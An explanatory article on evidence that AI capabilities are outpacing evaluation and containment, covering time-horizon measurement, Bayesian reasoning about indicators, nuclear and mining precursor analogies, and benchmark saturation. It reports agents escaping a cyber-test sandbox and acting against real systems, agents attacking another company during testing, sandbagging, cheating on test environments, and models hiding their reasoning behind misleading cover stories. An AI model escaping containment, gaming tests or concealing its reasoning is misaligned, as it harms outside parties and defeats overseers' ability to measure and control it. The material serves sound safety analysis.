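# Observable indicators that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluation and containment

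## What does it mean for AI capabilities to outpace evaluation and containment?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence also test it, limit what it can reach, and repair the damage when something goes wrong. In 2026, some researchers, officials and company employees argued that AI systems were gaining abilities faster than people could measure those abilities, confine the systems or recover from their failures. The argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

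Capability, in this debate, means what an AI system can do when someone uses it well, which may be far more than it usually does. A model that refuses almost every request to break into a computer network may still be able to break into one. An evaluation is a test or study meant to show what a system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent. Containment covers the technical and organisational limits on what a system can reach and affect, including the environment it runs in, its permissions and the monitoring around it. Recovery means noticing a failure, stopping it, repairing the damage and preventing a repeat.

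Capability, evaluation, containment and recovery all played a part in one episode at the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models. The institute was running a cyber evaluation on agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Containment failed in a small number of runs, when the agents went beyond their task and acted against real systems and real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that staff paused the riskiest cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how they design such tests. By 1 October they could resume most of the work.

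### From training to release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of developing a frontier model. (Over 100 experts guided the report, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.) Developers first collect and filter training data. In pre-training, they use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal settings until it has a broad base of knowledge. In post-training, they refine this base model with worked examples and rewards for good answers, alternating between training and testing until the results meet their specifications. Engineers then combine the model with other software, such as filters that block harmful content and tools that turn the model into an agent.

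A developer's own staff are often the first people to use a new model. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or instead of releasing it, and outsiders know little about it. Some models then go into restricted release, in which the developer gives access only to selected customers or blocks some abilities. General release opens the model to the public. The developer may keep the model on its own computers and let people use it through a website or a programming interface, or it may let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which it cannot recall once they are published.

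*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, states that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, especially as risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute's own case shows that an agent can cause trouble while engineers are still training or testing it, so safety testing can't wait until just before public release.

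The tests most directly relevant to danger are frontier capability assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines these in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* as procedures for determining whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. Testers usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep their actions from affecting other systems. The developer describes its tests and safeguards in a system card, a report it publishes with the model.

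A developer's safety framework is a published policy that says which capabilities require which safeguards, and so what should happen after a worrying test result. Frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability, such as real help with a biological weapon, at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. By December 2025, twenty companies had committed to such policies and twelve had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. Outside testing often depends on companies' goodwill too. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models.

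### Three claims in one

AI capabilities can outpace safeguards in three ways. The first is a measurement problem, in which tests no longer reveal what the models can do. The second is a containment problem, in which people know of the danger but can no longer confine it. The third is a recovery problem, in which failures happen and nobody repairs them in time. Each can occur without the others.

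Measurement was the first to fail in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models that year with extra safeguards because of what the models knew about biological and other weapons. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained at the time, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, that the companies could neither prove that the models posed a risk nor rule it out. This was apparent without any escape or accident, because the tests no longer gave a clear answer. At the AI Security Institute, the problem was containment. The testers knew the agents might be good at cyberattacks, which was why they were testing them. Recovery alone would fail at a developer whose tests are accurate and whose monitoring software flags every violation, but whose staff take six weeks to read the alerts.

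These failures need different remedies. A harder evaluation does not make a sandbox more secure, and a more secure sandbox does not help anyone notice an intrusion sooner. But one failure can cause another, because engineers build containment for the capability they have measured. If that measurement is too low, the containment will be too weak.

The amount of danger to contain also depends on who has the model, as Carter Musheno explains in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He counts a skill as a dangerous capability when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. A state weapons programme has already overcome most of these constraints and a novice has overcome few, so the same model may enable the state to cause harm while leaving the novice far short. Musheno also separates danger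 from misalignment, which is a model's failure to behave as its developers and users intended. A model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous without being misaligned, while breaking a trivial rule in an effort to be helpful is a harmless form of misalignment.

### Levels and rates

AI capabilities outpace evaluation and containment when they improve faster than evaluation and containment do. This comparison of rates doesn't by itself show how capable a model is or how good its safeguards are. Safeguards can be catching up with a model that is dangerous today, or falling behind one that is currently harmless.

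Suppose a model's capability could be measured by the longest harmful task it can complete, in hours of skilled human work. Suppose the strength of the safeguards could also be measured by the longest such task that the developer can reliably detect and stop.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A, capability | 10 hours | 16 hours | 22 hours |
| Lab A, safeguards | 2 hours | 12 hours | 22 hours |
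| Lab B, capability | 1 hour | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| Lab B, safeguards | 8 hours | 9 hours | 10 hours |

Lab A starts with eight hours' worth of harmful capability that nothing would stop. But its safeguards improve by ten hours a year and its model by six, so the shortfall halves in the first year and is gone by the end of the second. Lab B looks safe throughout the table, but its model gains three hours a year and its safeguards only one. If these rates hold, its model's capability will overtake its safeguards after three and a half years. Capability is therefore outpacing safeguards only at Lab B, even though Lab A is less safe at the start.

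Whether the gap is widening can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a third lab's model goes from 10 hours to 20 in a year while its safeguards go from 2 hours to 6. The shortfall has grown from 8 hours to 14, but it has shrunk as a proportion of capability, because the safeguards tripled while capability doubled. If both keep growing at those rates, the shortfall in hours will widen through the third year and disappear in the fourth. Researchers usually describe AI progress in doublings; Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can accomplish doubles about every seven months. Anyone who says the gap is widening should therefore specify whether they mean in absolute or proportional terms.

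Task length gives a rough measure of AI capability, but there is no comparable measure for evaluation and containment. Computer scientists cannot yet offer what Bengio and colleagues call "robust, quantifiable assurances" that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, so people who argue about the gap have to infer how far evaluation and containment have progressed.

Some accounts compare the pace of AI progress with the pace of institutions. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, as Bengio and colleagues observe, while major legislation typically takes years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likened political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. To show how fast AI had advanced, he said that models that could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier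 now wrote most of the software at the leading AI developers.

### Who makes the claim

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. Tests can understate a model's abilities. They can also overstate them, because they leave out the complications of real work or because the model met the same questions in training. CSIS gives an example from biology. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, where writing a protocol is only part of the job, found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on completing multi-stage work.

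Tests can also miss a danger. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In other experiments, models performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which is called sandbagging. No set of tests can anticipate every way the public will use a general-purpose system.

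Most of this shows that a gap exists, not how fast it is changing. On change over time, Bengio and colleagues say that reliable testing before release became harder over the previous year because models more commonly distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the policy site OECD.AI, reports an emerging consensus that the gap exists, but it relies on the same international report, so it adds agreement more than new evidence.

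The international report drew on research published before December 2025, and its account of AI capabilities was soon out of date. In February 2026 it listed mathematics problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published on the news site Axios, noted that by November an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

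Amodei (2026) treats outpacing as a difference in rates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called in September for companies to slow capability improvements so that risk prevention has time to keep up. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This forecast assumes that alignment will not improve as capabilities do.

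Amodei's plan, which does not ask anyone to stop training models, begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic immediately committed itself to this step. The next steps are common standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies, followed by an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Slowing down helps only if safeguards keep improving in the meantime, and he believes they now would. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on choices such as how carefully developers train and test a model, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back.

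On 24 November 2026, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that these models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the gap between what the best systems can do and people's ability to control them was still widening.

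She attributes part of the trouble to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests. It can also reward gaming the tests, and more capable models are better at that. Another part, according to her sources, is that the most advanced internal models show less of the step-by-step reasoning that models write before answering, and sometimes write a misleading cover story instead. Researchers have long monitored models by reading that reasoning, and they use it for both measurement and containment, so this change would damage both.

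Her sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely, and there was debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and also mentioned delays to the pre-training of a recent model. The sources' testimony carries some weight because they can see systems that outsiders cannot, and because what they say runs against their employers' commercial interest. But the sources are anonymous, "many employees" is given without a total, and no test results accompany the statements about control, so outsiders cannot work out how fast the gap is widening, or on what scale.

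Some doubts about the claim rest on evidence. Bengio and colleagues themselves judged that general-purpose systems were, on the whole, becoming more reliable and secure, and CSIS stresses that anyone with a capable model would still need materials, laboratories and institutions to produce a biological or nuclear weapon. Other doubts concern who is making the claim. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Amodei's company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for the race to slow down.

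## What makes a sign count as evidence for or against the claim?

Amodei has commercial interests, so he might have given the same warning even if safeguards had been keeping up. The same doubt applies to every other sign. An observation supports the claim only if it is more likely when capabilities are outpacing safeguards than when they are not. An observation that is equally likely in both cases is not evidence, however alarming it looks.

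Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic. It is simplest with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × (probability of the sign if the claim is true ÷ probability of the sign if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone starts at odds of 1 to 1 and thinks a sign has a 60% chance of appearing if capability is outpacing safeguards and a 20% chance if it isn't. The ratio is 3, so seeing the sign moves the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If the sign had a 60% chance of appearing either way, the ratio would be 1 and the odds wouldn't change.

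The absence of a sign is also evidence. In the same example, the sign fails to appear 40% of the time if the claim is true and 80% of the time if it is false, so its absence halves the odds, to 1 to 2. Anyone who would treat an AI agent's escape as evidence that containment is failing must therefore treat a year without one as some evidence that containment is holding, provided that someone was checking for escapes.

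Nobody knows the true probabilities for AI, so two careful people may put very different numbers into the formula. It is still useful because they have to estimate how often they would expect the sign if they were wrong. A developer might hold back a model because it has lost control of the model or because its tests caught a problem in time, so the ratio could be close to 1, and the sign would barely count either way. Since the claim is about rates, testing it requires comparable observations from different dates rather than a single escape.

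### Signs that share a cause

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two signs is valid only if, whether the claim is true or false, seeing one sign doesn't make the other more likely. In that case, two signs with a ratio of 3 each raise even odds to 9 to 1. But suppose two newspapers report that a company can't control its latest model, and both rely on the same engineer. Once one newspaper has run the story, the other is just as likely to run it whether the engineer is right or wrong. The second report therefore has a ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 3 to 1.

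Research on mining accidents shows how large this error can be. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) studied 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether a mine's lesser incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. They first tested each of four kinds of incident alone, then put all four into one model with the hours people worked.

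| One more incident of this kind | Multiplies the odds of a fatal year by (alone) | Multiplies the odds by (all together, with hours worked) |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury that cost working days | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Lesser reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Multiplying the separate figures would suggest that a mine with one more incident of each kind had about nine times the odds of a death the next year, but the joint figures multiply to only about 1.4. Big mines have more incidents of every kind and more deaths, so most of the apparent warning came from their size.

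Forecasts of AI progress can share causes in the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, reviews predictions of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates, and the report treats this agreement between independent methods as strengthening the evidence. But the people behind all three read the same news and watch the same benchmark scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate findings would be.

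### How counts mislead

A count of incidents means little without the exposure, which is the number of runs, users or hours over which incidents could have happened. If a company's agents misbehave 10 times in a million runs one year and 20 times in four million runs the next, the count has doubled but the rate has halved. In the mining data, mines that had a death averaged 5.48 injuries that caused missed workdays in the year before, against 0.53 at other mines. The difference was tenfold by count, but only about twofold per 200,000 hours worked.

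It is harder to choose the right measure of exposure for AI. A model has fewer chances to do damage in a thousand short conversations than in a week of work as an agent with internet access. If people give models longer tasks, incidents per run may rise even while incidents per hour of work fall.

Better detection can also raise the number of recorded incidents. A company that installs a good monitor will find misbehaviour it used to miss, so it will look worse even as it becomes safer. It can check for this by running the new monitor on its old logs. If the old logs contain as many incidents as the new ones for the same amount of work, its agents' behaviour has not changed.

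Outsiders often see only the incidents that companies choose to disclose, so a candid company with few incidents may look worse than a secretive one with many. Even compulsory reporting has gaps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also oversees medical uses of radioactive material, publishes an annual report on the most serious events. Because of a staff oversight, the agency did not identify a possible case at a Missouri hospital from fiscal year 2023 until July 2025.

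Goodhart's law also applies, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If regulators judge developers by the number of incidents they report, developers can lower the number by preventing incidents or by defining them more narrowly. Tests also become less informative. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish them, and that researchers have found test questions in models' training data.

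Goodhart's law is a particular problem for leading indicators, the signs that change before serious harm occurs, such as test results or the time staff take to answer an alert. Lagging indicators, such as deaths or financial losses, are harder to fake, but they change too late to prevent the harm. Near misses, in which a safeguard fails without causing serious harm, are attractive because they are real failures that still leave time to act. Other industries have been learning to interpret them for decades.

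### Precursors in nuclear power

In September 1977 a relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open, but the reactor's core survived. Eighteen months later a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the core melted. That summer the NRC set up a programme to find other events that could have ended the same way. The NRC later estimated that the 1977 event had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

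The programme starts from the reports that plants must file when a safety function fails or degrades, or when they depart from their licensed conditions. Reviewers discard about 85% of these. For many of the rest, analysts use a risk model of the chains of failures that could end in core damage. They treat the failures that happened as certain, assume the remaining safeguards have their usual reliability, and calculate the probability of core damage. Suppose a plant loses power from the grid and one of its two backup generators fails. If the other generator fails one time in 50, and the crew then fails to restore power one time in 20, the event had a one in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage.

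The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally counts an event as a precursor if it had at least a one in a million chance of leading to core damage, and as a significant precursor if the chance was at least one in 1,000. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown failed at Salem 1, a reactor in New Jersey, and operators shut it down by hand within seconds. Nothing was damaged, but the NRC put the probability of core damage at one in 200.

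The severity of events matters far more than their number. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors over ten years, two of which account for about 65% of the total estimated risk. A regulator that only counted events would have treated those two like the other 72. The number of precursors showed no significant trend, which the NRC took as evidence that the industry's risk management was working. This evidence is weak, because a moderate rise could easily go unnoticed with only about seven events a year.

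For longer comparisons, Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, warned against inferring overall trends in risk from the programme's reports, because its selection criteria and models had changed so much. The NRC thinks it undercounted precursors in the 1970s and 1980s, when reviewers usually ignored the failure of one piece of safety equipment if a backup was still available. It still concludes that safety has improved significantly since plants began operating, but cautions that precursor data should be only one input to that judgement.

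Sattison attributes the programme's success to conditions that AI mostly lacks. The law required plants to report, inspectors stationed permanently at every plant could spot omissions, and penalties were severe. Analysts also had mature models of how a reactor fails. There is no accepted model of the steps from a misbehaving AI agent to a catastrophe, so nobody can calculate how close an escape came to causing one. Multiplying failure rates is also risky, because the failures may not be independent. Two generators fail independently unless they share a fault, but a model skilled enough to get out of its sandbox may, for the same reason, be skilled enough to deceive the software that monitors it.

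### The accident triangle

Factories and mines have long used a simpler method. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, an American safety researcher, concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers drew these ratios as a triangle, and many inferred that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would reduce the deaths at the top.

Heinrich's ratio has doubtful origins. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* recounts two objections from the safety consultant Fred Manuele, that Heinrich revised the numbers in later editions of his book without explanation and that his original files no longer exist. In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), Manuele complained that safety professionals had come to accept myths as fact. According to Yorio and Moore, he argues that deaths and severe injuries often occur without any warning from lesser incidents.

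*Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, a study of seven multinational companies, found that the triangle described injuries accurately but did not predict them. Minor injuries did outnumber serious ones, but in no constant ratio. Over 15 years, the rate of nonfatal injuries in the United States had fallen by 51%, but the rate of deaths by only 25.5%. The researchers argued that this was because most small accidents could never have become big ones, and judged that only 21% of reported cases could realistically have killed or seriously injured someone. The official injury log records a foot broken by stepping on a rock in the car park the same way as a foot run over by a forklift, but only the forklift could have killed someone.

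The causes also differed. Breakdowns in life-saving rules, such as those for working at heights, accounted for 42% of the cases with serious potential and none of the rest. However, the researchers deliberately excluded fires and explosions that killed several people, which are probably the closest industrial counterpart to an AI catastrophe.

Yorio and Moore's results give Heinrich more support. After controlling for hours worked and other injuries, they found that each event that hurt nobody raised the odds of a death the next year by 2%. So near misses help predict deaths, though far less than a fixed ratio implies. Whether the data formed a triangle depended on how the researchers sorted injuries by severity.

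For AI, this means sorting incidents by what they could have led to. An agent ignoring a formatting instruction a thousand times is little evidence of whether it would break into another company's computers. The triangle's defenders and critics could test it because the mines in the study had 668 years with at least one death, but AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so nobody can check which small failures predict large ones.

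### Near misses as reassurance

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a near miss they know all about. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that organisations struggle to learn from near misses because they judge them as successes and so feel safer. In one of their experiments, everyone saw the same data on past failures, but only one group also read about earlier near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option.

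In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened.

An escape that staff stop can be evidence that safeguards are weak. Suppose a developer does not know whether its safeguards are strong or weak. If they are strong, an agent gets out of its sandbox in 10% of tests, and staff then stop it 99% of the time. If they are weak, an agent gets out in 40% of tests, and staff stop it 80% of the time. The chance that an agent gets out and staff stop it in any one test is therefore 9.9% with strong safeguards and 32% with weak ones, a likelihood ratio of more than 3 to 1 in favour of weak safeguards. Someone who compares only the 99% and 80% will feel slightly reassured, because they have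 ignored how much more often agents get out when safeguards are weak.

These experiments fit AI imperfectly. The people in them faced familiar hazards, such as hurricanes, and a house that survives one storm gives some evidence of how it will withstand the next. A developer that gets through a near miss with one model may face a much more capable model a few months later, so it has even less reason to feel safe. However, news stories about AI near misses are often alarming, which may lead readers to overestimate the danger.

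### Indicators that trigger a response

An indicator is more useful when people decide in advance what they will do about it. The NRC (1999) was measuring itself against a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year, so it would have known at once if it had missed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends a stricter version for AI, in which developers pair a key risk indicator, a measurable stand-in for the level of risk, with a key control indicator, a measurable stand-in for how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a threshold too.

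For example, a developer might commit to a rule that if a model can complete half of a set of realistic cyberattacks, the monitors on it must catch 99% of attempted attacks in testing. If they catch only 90%, the developer should pause development or release until they improve. These two results together would measure the gap between capabilities and safeguards that this debate is about.

Few companies have committed to anything so definite. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the safety organisation SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria in December 2025. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified.

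The frameworks also make it easy for companies to avoid acting. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which would let them all lower their standards together. Some weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so the standard was not impossibly high.

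These scores rate written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The criteria come from a risk management proposal whose lead author also co-wrote the assessment, so the scores partly measure agreement with SaferAI. Low scores are also weak evidence that safeguards are falling behind, because companies could write vague frameworks whether or not that were true. The vagueness is a bigger problem for gathering evidence, because if a company never says which result would make it stop, outsiders can't tell whether it has passed that point.

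Part of the trouble is that the underlying methods are immature. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI risk standards predate frontier models and were meant for narrow systems, which do one kind of task. A general-purpose model's abilities depend on the instructions and tools it receives, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse it. There is no stable scientific consensus to build new standards on, and some emerging safety practices may undermine established risk management. A short list of known problems is as ambiguous as a low incident count because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the areas where they found few open problems may be ones that researchers have barely explored.

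Sarma and colleagues found similar gaps in forecasting. The field has no collection of forecasts that have come true or failed, which researchers would need to learn whose predictions to trust. It also lacks benchmarks that resist saturation and gaming, continuous information about what models can do, and independent checks on influential forecasting models. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several leading indicators in real time and setting explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks without human help, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both of these triggers measure only capability, so neither could show by itself that safeguards were falling behind.

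## Can the tests still measure what the strongest models can do?

A trigger based on capability works only if someone can tell when a model has reached it. The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. In 2026 the strongest models could do most of METR's tasks, and the estimates became too uncertain to put much of an upper limit on the models' time horizons.

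### From task times to a time horizon

METR starts with tasks it can grade, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, has 228 of them. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the average time of their successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs each model on each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and records how often the model succeeds.

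Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% to near 0% as tasks get longer. It plots task length on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling counts as an equal step. The curve can be written as:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^k)

The number k sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, the probability is 50% whatever k is. With k at 1 and a horizon of four hours, a model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 33% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would therefore be one hour.

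To calculate an error range, METR repeatedly draws random samples from its tasks and runs, refits the curve to each sample, and reports the range that contains 95% of the resulting estimates.

METR (2026) explained in January that a model with a five-hour horizon can replace five hours of continuous human labour with a 50% success rate, and that it usually finishes much faster than a person would. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works alone.

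The human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that an error in them as large as the usual difference between two people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, and the claim that capabilities are outpacing evaluation depends more on how fast horizons grow than on how long they are. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

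Equal multiples may not be equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through most of this range between GPT-4, at about 3.5 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, at about an hour, so some of the growth in those years took relatively little improvement in ability. At the longer lengths where current models are, difficulty does rise almost steadily with the logarithm of human time.

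### What a wide interval means

Evaluators can estimate an upper limit on a model's ability only from the tasks it fails. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, the results fit a time horizon of 20 hours about as well as one of 60, and the upper end of the error range rises.

| Model | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 | 2.7 |
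| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 5.3 to 66 | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 | 8.5 to 55 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating scored as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | 877 |

The width of the range is itself an indicator because it grows when models improve and shrinks when METR adds harder tasks. For Opus 4.5, the upper end was 4.4 times the central estimate on the old suite. After METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end fell to 2.3 times the central estimate. The range widened again with the next models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributed the wide range for Opus 4.6 to a nearly saturated suite. In January she had guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end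 of the year. Within weeks she thought her forecasts were much too conservative, even though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were as long as its estimate for Mythos Preview. METR's scale is also weakest for long tasks, because METR had estimated the human time for most tasks of eight hours or more instead of measuring it.

METR is a nonprofit, and a wide interval may only mean that nobody has paid for enough long tasks. That would be less alarming and easier to fix, but anyone who needs an upper limit today would still lack a useful one.

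### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR says a model is cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run with the same agent software, and more tasks would not have solved this problem.

METR usually scores cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success raises the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond what the suite can reliably measure. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, but this leaves several of the most informative long tasks without data, and the range runs up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

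No way of scoring cheating is clearly right. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, since the model might have managed the task honestly, but counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it never showed. The choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by a factor of about 24 or more. That is at least 4.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at METR's recent pace. METR said none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

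### How long a test lasts

A simple formula shows how soon models will outgrow a suite. Call the best model's current horizon H, the longest task in the suite L and the doubling time D. After a time t the horizon will be H × 2^(t ÷ D), and it will reach the longest task when 2^(t ÷ D) equals L ÷ H. So:

time left = D × log₂(L ÷ H)

METR's doubling time for AI time horizons was 105 days in spring 2026. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Going from 16 hours to 64 takes two doublings, which would take about seven months at either rate, or 13 months at the 2019 to 2025 average of one doubling every 196 days.

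This is only a rough guide. A suite with few tasks near its maximum length becomes imprecise well before a model's horizon reaches that length, as METR's did. But a model whose horizon equals the longest task still fails half the time at that length, so the suite can still distinguish it from a better model for a while.

A test suite's useful life grows only with the logarithm of the length of its longest tasks. A suite that goes up to 128 hours lasts just 3.6 months longer than one that goes up to 64, yet its longest tasks take a person twice as long. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks of 64 hours would take 6,400 hours of skilled work, about three and a half years for one person. At $150 an hour, that comes to $960,000, before anyone has designed or checked the tasks. Hiring twenty people would cut the timing work to eight weeks, but only if enough specialists are willing to do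 it.

METR released its original data in March 2025, the next version in January 2026, and a new suite with much longer tasks in November 2026. The releases were about ten months apart, and at the current pace horizons grow nearly sevenfold in that time. Each version therefore needs tasks about seven times as long as the last to keep the same headroom, and timing people on them costs about seven times as much. METR has kept going partly by timing fewer people, and Faisal reports that most human times in the November suite are estimates. This keeps the test ahead of the models but makes its scale less certain.

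*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by the METR researchers behind the new suite (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that measuring those capabilities is becoming more difficult. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

### Benchmarks that stop telling models apart

Other tests are also becoming less able to distinguish the strongest models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks that major developers cite in their technical reports. It calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable in practice. Its index compares the spread among the top models' scores with the measurement uncertainty. If five models score between 91% and 93% and each score could be off by two points,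 the scores can't reliably rank the models.

The second condition matters because scores can also bunch together far below the ceiling. The researchers call this stagnation. A new kind of model can end it, as happened with the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation. Some popular remedies didn't help. Benchmarks with secret questions were about as saturated as public ones, and open-ended benchmarks were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks in many languages appeared less saturated only because they were newer.

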